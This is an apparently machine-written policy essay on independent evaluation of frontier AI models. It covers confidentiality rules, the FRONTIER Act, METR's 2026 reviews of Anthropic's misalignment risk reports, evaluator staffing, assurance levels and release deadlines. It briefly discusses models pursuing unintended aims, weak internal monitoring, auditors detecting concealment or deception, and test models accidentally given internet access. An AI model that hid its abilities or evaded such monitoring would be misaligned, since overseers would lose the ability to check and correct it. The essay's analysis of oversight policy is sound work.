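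A trade secret, such as an efficient training method, is valuable because competitors don't know it. An evaluator may have to read about it but rarely needs to publish it. A model's weights are the numbers that the developer sets by training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Evaluators can do most of their work without a copy of the weights. Dangerous findings, such as a method for getting weapons instructions from a model, often come from the evaluators themselves, who therefore have to protect them from the start.

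METR had six levels of confidentiality in February 2026. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only researchers evaluating that model can see its answers. New staff practise responding to awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes putting sensitive information in the name of a calendar event and betting in a public prediction market on a subject one has inside knowledge of.

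These precautions also keep some information from the public. METR asks its staff not to make sweeping remarks outside official communications, such as that no company is close to a certain ability. This is reasonable, because even denying that one has access to a model can reveal something. But it limits what the people who know most about unreleased models can say about them, which makes their published reports more important.

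The Frontier Model Forum, describing its members' practices in 2025, recommends that developers provide only the minimum information necessary and protect training data and model weights. It also recommends that evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and show that they can keep information safe before they receive it. Requiring proof of security first is right, but the minimum-information rule is harder to apply, because an evaluator looking for a problem that nobody has noticed cannot always explain in advance which document it needs. If the developer decides what is necessary, it can also use the rule as a pretext for refusing access.

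### Security rules and redactions

The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose security rules on both kinds of evaluator, but the limits on those rules would differ. A developer could forbid a compliance auditor from taking notes, copying documents or working outside the company's premises. Rules for an IVO would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would also have to disclose in its report any important limit on its access.

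The rules for IVOs are better, since an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a disputed finding. The bill also requires IVOs to keep the materials supporting each assessment for at least five years, which would make a general ban on copying hard to justify. But the list of reasons for imposing security rules on an IVO is too short. Read literally, it does not cover a rule meant only to prevent leaks of instructions for a biological weapon. Congress should add public safety and national security, which the bill already allows as reasons for imposing such rules on compliance auditors.

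The developer would publish the IVO's report and describe and justify each redaction. It could redact material only where reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. Officials could ask for the unredacted report and its supporting material. The Under Secretary, the federal Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review of any redaction they thought too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

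This procedure has two weaknesses. The IVO could not request a review, although it would know best whether a redaction had changed the meaning of its report. Letting the IVO challenge redactions would be a simple improvement. Journalists also could not obtain the unredacted material through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts it. The exemption protects real secrets, but the public would then depend on officials to object to redactions.

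Anthropic's June 2026 framework would bar evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential information, but would generally let them publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. Evaluators would also say publicly whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered.

That default is better than requiring the developer's approval, because the developer would have to identify a secret before it could object. But the framework does not name anyone to decide whether a disputed fact is confidential, while the FRONTIER Act does. A law could combine the two by letting evaluators publish by default and having an official decide within 30 days when the developer and evaluator disagree. The evidence should also stay in a sealed file at the developer, so that a second team can check the report even if the first was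 forbidden to keep anything.

### METR's October 2026 review

METR's review of a section of Anthropic's August risk report shows what an evaluator can learn from a single confidential document. The section concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave eight main claims to support its argument that the risk was low. One was that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another was that Anthropic's precautions would probably limit the harm from misalignment that the company knew about or that appeared only in certain situations. That claim depends partly on how well Anthropic monitors its models.

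Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. METR had broader access a year earlier, when it reviewed another Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It also saw a draft review by one of Anthropic's own teams, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. When access is voluntary, a company can reduce it from one review to the next without breaking any rule.

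The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards or to training meant to make the models behave well. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

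A reader of the public report could therefore have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason matters because risk that is low thanks to strong safeguards may stay low as models improve, but if risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, every improvement makes the conclusion less secure. Under the test proposed in Anthropic's own framework, a reader of the public version should be able to understand most of the reasoning and reach an overall conclusion about risk similar to that of someone who has seen everything. On METR's account, the August report did reasonably well on the overall conclusion but poorly on the reasoning about monitoring.

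Anthropic did not use its veto. METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments, and none of the changes altered a conclusion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could probably have justified withholding the examples from the public as details of its risk-prevention mechanisms, but the government could still have read them.

### More access, more redactions

The terms changed soon afterwards, when METR's six-member team began to receive employee-like access, company hardware and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto over the team's risk analysis.

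For its November assessment, METR saw a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from that assessment. In October, METR had seen much less and Anthropic had redacted nothing. An evaluator with deeper access learns more that a competitor would want to know, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a developer has been.

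METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. A second evaluator with the same access would help more than a longer description of the redactions, because it could report whether it interpreted the evidence the same way.

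Evaluators can also say what they would have concluded from the public evidence alone. METR (2026) did something similar in the spring, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. Readers can learn from such a statement how much the evidence they cannot see changed the result, without learning any secrets. The law should protect an evaluator's right to make it.

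### Would wider access cause more leaks?

Developers can fairly object that each additional person with access is a possible source of leaks. Evaluators who study a model's token probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design. Their computers may also be easier to attack than the developer's. In March 2026, thieves stole one of METR's account keys despite its careful rules, although the key worked only for public models.

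However, the number of extra people is small. If 1,000 employees of a developer already have comparable access, six evaluators add 0.6% to the number of people who could leak. Even if each evaluator were five times as likely to leak as an employee, the total risk would rise by only 3%. These figures are invented, and the increase would be larger if every developer admitted ten organisations at once. Still, they suggest that a few evaluators working on the developer's own machines add only modestly to a risk it already accepts.

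How the developer provides access matters more than how many people receive it. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can study a model's internals through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers can also limit each evaluator to the material they need, record every file they open, and set their accounts to expire automatically. Other industries already use such methods. These methods take staff time to set up, and some newer technical ones are still too slow for very large models.

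A test can also go wrong without anyone leaking a secret. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A law that gives evaluators access to models without safeguards should therefore require the evaluators to show that they can contain those models.

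These dangers justify the strictest precautions for weights and for models without safeguards. They are a much weaker reason to withhold records of how often a company's monitoring failed, because an evaluator can read those in a locked room without being able to copy or run anything. Such records alone would also have revealed the weakness that METR found in October. Legislators who worry about leaks could start by guaranteeing access to records and staff, then extend the right to models' internals as evaluators prove they can handle them.

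## Staff, expertise and speed under each scheme

A right to inspect a developer's records helps only if qualified people have time to read them. About a dozen organisations have recently done demanding outside work on closed frontier models. They include METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio, the contractor Faculty, and the British and American government institutes. METR has 35 staff, and the British institute has more than 100 technical employees.

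There seems to be no reliable count of evaluators, but the size of the AI safety field gives a rough upper limit. Longterm Wiki summarises an estimate that about 600 people did technical AI safety work of any kind in 2025, a number growing by 21% a year, which would make about 730 in 2026. Many of them do research that has little to do with testing developers' models, so probably a few hundred people at most can do the hardest evaluations.

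Six companies have promised the US government that they will engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026, which will test the supply of auditors. If each auditor used a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, the six audits would need 36 people, one more than METR's whole staff. Stan reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, so an auditor hired in December might start before the standards it should check are settled.

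Evaluators of frontier AI models are expensive to hire. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year. Developers' pay for the same people is harder to establish, but METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI companies, which suggests that developers' base pay is in a similar range. Developers can also offer shares, which a non-profit cannot.

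### Is talent the missing piece?

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to say that fundraising partly limited its hiring. By August 2026 she was saying that METR could raise the money it needed and that hiring was limited by the supply of talent. She would ideally make the team many times larger, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider interview. METR's funding commitments of about $71 million support her account. That sum would cover its present staff for more than four years at $460,000 per person per year, the cost AVERI plans for.

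Five days after that report, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued the opposite in Fortune. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, they write that the missing piece "isn't technical talent" but a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. They say that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms already have much of the expertise. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for licensed evaluators, so he has a reason to be optimistic about how fast a market could grow. Freedman and Hadfield also concede that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the developers.

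Freedman and Hadfield are right that the skills exist outside the developers, but Barnes is talking about how many people have them. METR has plenty of money and offers salaries close to developers' own, yet it can't hire quickly, which suggests that a lack of demand isn't the whole problem. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, found similar worries among supporters of compulsory auditing. Nat Purser of AVERI called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one.

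Freedman and Hadfield have a better case for ordinary engineering work. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many machine-learning researchers work at 403 consultancies, which have about 3.3 million employees in total. They estimated about 1,121, with an 80% confidence interval of 252 to 3,165. Their method is crude. It identified only nine such researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which they attribute to settings designed for consultancies.

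Schons and colleagues also gave eight firms a three-day trial, asking them to extend a method for making a model forget what it has learned. They recommended three firms and conditionally recommended two more. Prices across the trial ranged from $45 to $350 an hour. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had approached 97 firms to find these eight. Even very good consultancies wanted an outside expert to set the direction of the research. The scarcest people therefore seem to be those who can decide what to test and interpret the results.

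### Four levels of assurance

The number of people an evaluation needs depends on how much confidence it should give. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and at each higher level the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Time | Main access | Rough cost | Forecast readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of a model, some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
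| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Token probabilities, logs, safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Models' internals and any company process | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification | Hardware, training data and surprise inspections as well | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

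An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but accepts most of the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks whether staff follow its policies, and so can detect carelessness or cherry-picked results. An AAL-3 auditor should detect most concealment. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company may be actively deceiving them, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that this level might be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

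These forecasts date from January 2026. The nearest thing to AAL-2 since then is METR's work inside Anthropic, which Anthropic announced in October, after the forecast period had ended. METR's access matches or exceeds AAL-2, but its team had been there for less than two months by early December. AAL-2 also requires an accredited auditor, and California has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an IVO. The AAL-2 forecast was therefore too optimistic by at least several months, although it was conditional on investment in common methods and in protecting companies' secrets.

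The dates for the higher levels have not arrived, but AAL-3 looks unlikely to meet its target of early 2027. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a developer's systems. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the techniques included cryptographic proofs and repeating a developer's computations. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would need such tools, and the researchers were still working out how to make them practical.

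### Release dates and legal deadlines

An AAL-1 audit fits into a release schedule. METR made its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 about seven weeks before Anthropic released the model, and in December 2025 Apollo Research was advertising for an engineer to test major developers' models every couple of weeks. An AAL-2 audit takes too long to fit. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and a four-month audit starting then would have ended in January, about two months after Anthropic released its next models. At AAL-2 and above, an auditor has to follow the company continuously and update its conclusions as new models appear.

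The FRONTIER Act, which Irwin considers unlikely to pass in this Congress, takes that approach. Under the US House text, a licensed IVO would assess a very large developer continuously and report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on that response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send the government a summary that includes the IVO's opinion.

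The bill sets out a faster procedure for cases where a new ability or a change to a model invalidates an earlier favourable finding. The IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the government. The developer would then have up to seven days to reply, and the IVO up to seven more to give its opinion. But the bill would not require an IVO to approve a model before release. The developer would only have to publish its own risk assessments by the release date and state how far it had used a third party.

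Six months is a long time in this field. METR's original measurements showed that the length of software task the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that rate continues, the growth between two six-monthly reports is:

**2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 times**

A bill in Massachusetts would require evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. In that time, the length of the tasks that models can complete would double. With quarterly reports, it would grow about 1.7 times between reports. Longer tasks do not translate directly into greater danger, but a report that is nearly six months old could describe a much weaker model than the one in use. The IVO's supplemental reports would therefore matter more than the regular ones, and the bill relies on the IVO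 to notice when a supplemental report is due.

### A stronger model in three weeks

Suppose a developer plans to release a stronger model in 21 days, which gives evaluators 15 working days. An evaluator with an existing agreement might need two of those days to set up its accounts and tests, while a newcomer might need eight for contracts and security checks. These figures are invented to show where each scheme would lose time.

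**The developer chooses.** The developer calls an evaluator it has worked with before, and a team of six starts on the third working day with 78 person-days for testing. The team's skills probably suit the model, because the developer knows what the model is good at. The team may miss dangers that the developer left out of the assignment, such as risks from how staff already use the model inside the company. Only the developer can delay the release.

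**The developer chooses from a licensed list.** Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would already have an IVO with a right of access, so six people who know the company's records could start on the first day and have 90 person-days. But the bill does not expressly require the developer to tell the IVO in advance about a release, so the IVO might have to ask.

The legal deadlines could also be too long. If the IVO concluded on day 15 that its earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, its supplemental report would be due on day 22, a day after the release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk on day 15, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce by day 18. The Secretary could then suspend the release with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the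 danger was too close. Only the developer could delay the release for a serious problem that fell short of an imminent catastrophe.

**A public body assigns an evaluator at random.** If the agency drew an evaluator only when it learned of the release, a new team of six would have at most 42 person-days and would spend many of them learning how the company works. The team would probably run its standard tests competently but miss problems that appear only in the developer's own tools. If the agency had already drawn an evaluator for a two-year term, the team could start on the first day, as a licensed IVO could. A law would have to give the agency the power to delay a release, since assignment alone does not.

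**A philanthropic evaluator tests the model.** METR might have only three people free, giving it 39 person-days. They would be very good at investigating whether people could lose control of the model, but would need outside help with biology. METR could also decline because it was busy. If the developer did not invite METR, METR would have to wait until day 22 and test the public version. METR could not delay the release, but it could say publicly that it had too little time.

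**A government institute tests the model.** The British institute could assign a dozen people under an existing agreement, for a total of 156 person-days, and they could draw on classified knowledge about weapons. They might still miss failures in the developer's internal monitoring, because a voluntary agreement to test a model need not cover the developer's records. The institute could warn ministers, who could pressure the developer, but neither it nor its American counterpart has the legal power to delay a release.

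In this example, an evaluator's speed depends mostly on whether it is already in place and has enough free staff. Random assignment is slow only if the draw comes late. The table compares the schemes more generally.

| Scheme | Capacity | Expertise | Confidentiality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses | Best teams may be busy | Close match, but developer defines the task | Few outsiders, under private contracts | Days |
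| Developer chooses from licensed list | Limited by number of licences | Regulator sets a minimum | Legal duties; government sees reports | Immediate if already engaged |
| Random assignment | Conflicts of interest shrink the pool | Depends on who is eligible | Rotation spreads secrets more widely | Immediate in a standing term, weeks after a new draw |
| Philanthropic evaluator | Small teams | Strong in fields donors support | Depends on a small organisation's security | Days, if invited and free |
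| Government institute | Large in Britain, small in the US | Classified knowledge, but slower hiring | Strong protection, less publication | Days under an existing agreement |

Some of the attackers who target developers also target small evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in May attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR then increased its spending on security. Every new evaluator that a scheme creates will need similar protection before it can safely handle an unreleased model, which will slow the growth of evaluation capacity.

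### Standing appointments

The simplest way to save time is to appoint the evaluator before the developer announces a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments be continuous, with detailed reports at least quarterly and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. A standing team can examine early versions of a model and would not have to spend the last three weeks before release learning where the developer keeps its records.

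A standing team occupies evaluators even when the developer has nothing new to release. Teams of six at six companies would take up 36 of the field's best evaluators all year. A smaller permanent team of two or three, joined by specialists before a major release, would use scarce people better. A public body should appoint the permanent evaluators, or at least have to approve the end of any appointment, so that the developer cannot dismiss a critic.

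### Subcontracted specialists

Few evaluators can cover biology, hacking and a company's internal controls equally well. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. Subcontractors would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. A licence applicant would also have to list its proposed subcontractors, so adding an unlisted specialist during a three-week assessment could be awkward. The regulator could avoid this by approving a common list of specialists in advance.

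Consultancies could supply much of the engineering. If one senior evaluator could direct five consultants, the 36 places in the earlier example would need only six senior people. The ratio is a guess, but it fits the finding that good consultancies want someone else to set the direction. But many large consultancies also sell services to AI developers or depend on their products. Smaller firms may have fewer conflicts of interest, though Schons and colleagues found they tended to have too few staff to spare.

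### Automated testing

AI agents can run tests, score answers and read transcripts far faster than people can, but they are much less help in deciding what to test. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The underlying study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Evaluators will therefore need new tests regularly, and for now people have to design them.

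Taylor (2026), who set up the US institute and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI's abilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. Shared tools would save each evaluator from building its own, and would particularly help a newly assigned team. Each evaluator would still need some private questions. Automation would save the most time if it handled the routine tests in the first few days, leaving experts free to investigate unexpected results.

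### Start-up grants and training

A public body or foundation could also pay for new evaluators. At AVERI's planned cost per person, a team of six would cost about $5.5 million over two years. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle accreditation and funding and protect evaluators' independence. AVERI plans to do only some pilot audits, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*.

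Grants could move experts from one evaluator to another without adding any to the field. If a new group hired six people from METR, developers would have another organisation to choose from, but the total number of staff would be the same. Grants should therefore pay for training as well as salaries. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, who have many of the necessary technical skills and could use the extra income. METR has had some success with this kind of recruit. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from leading doctoral programmes and giving permanent jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors.

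Training evaluators takes time, so a compulsory system would need a temporary arrangement. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin that they were drafting a bill to have the government do some of the work while independent evaluators built capacity. This is sensible, but the American institute is so small that the government would have to hire first.
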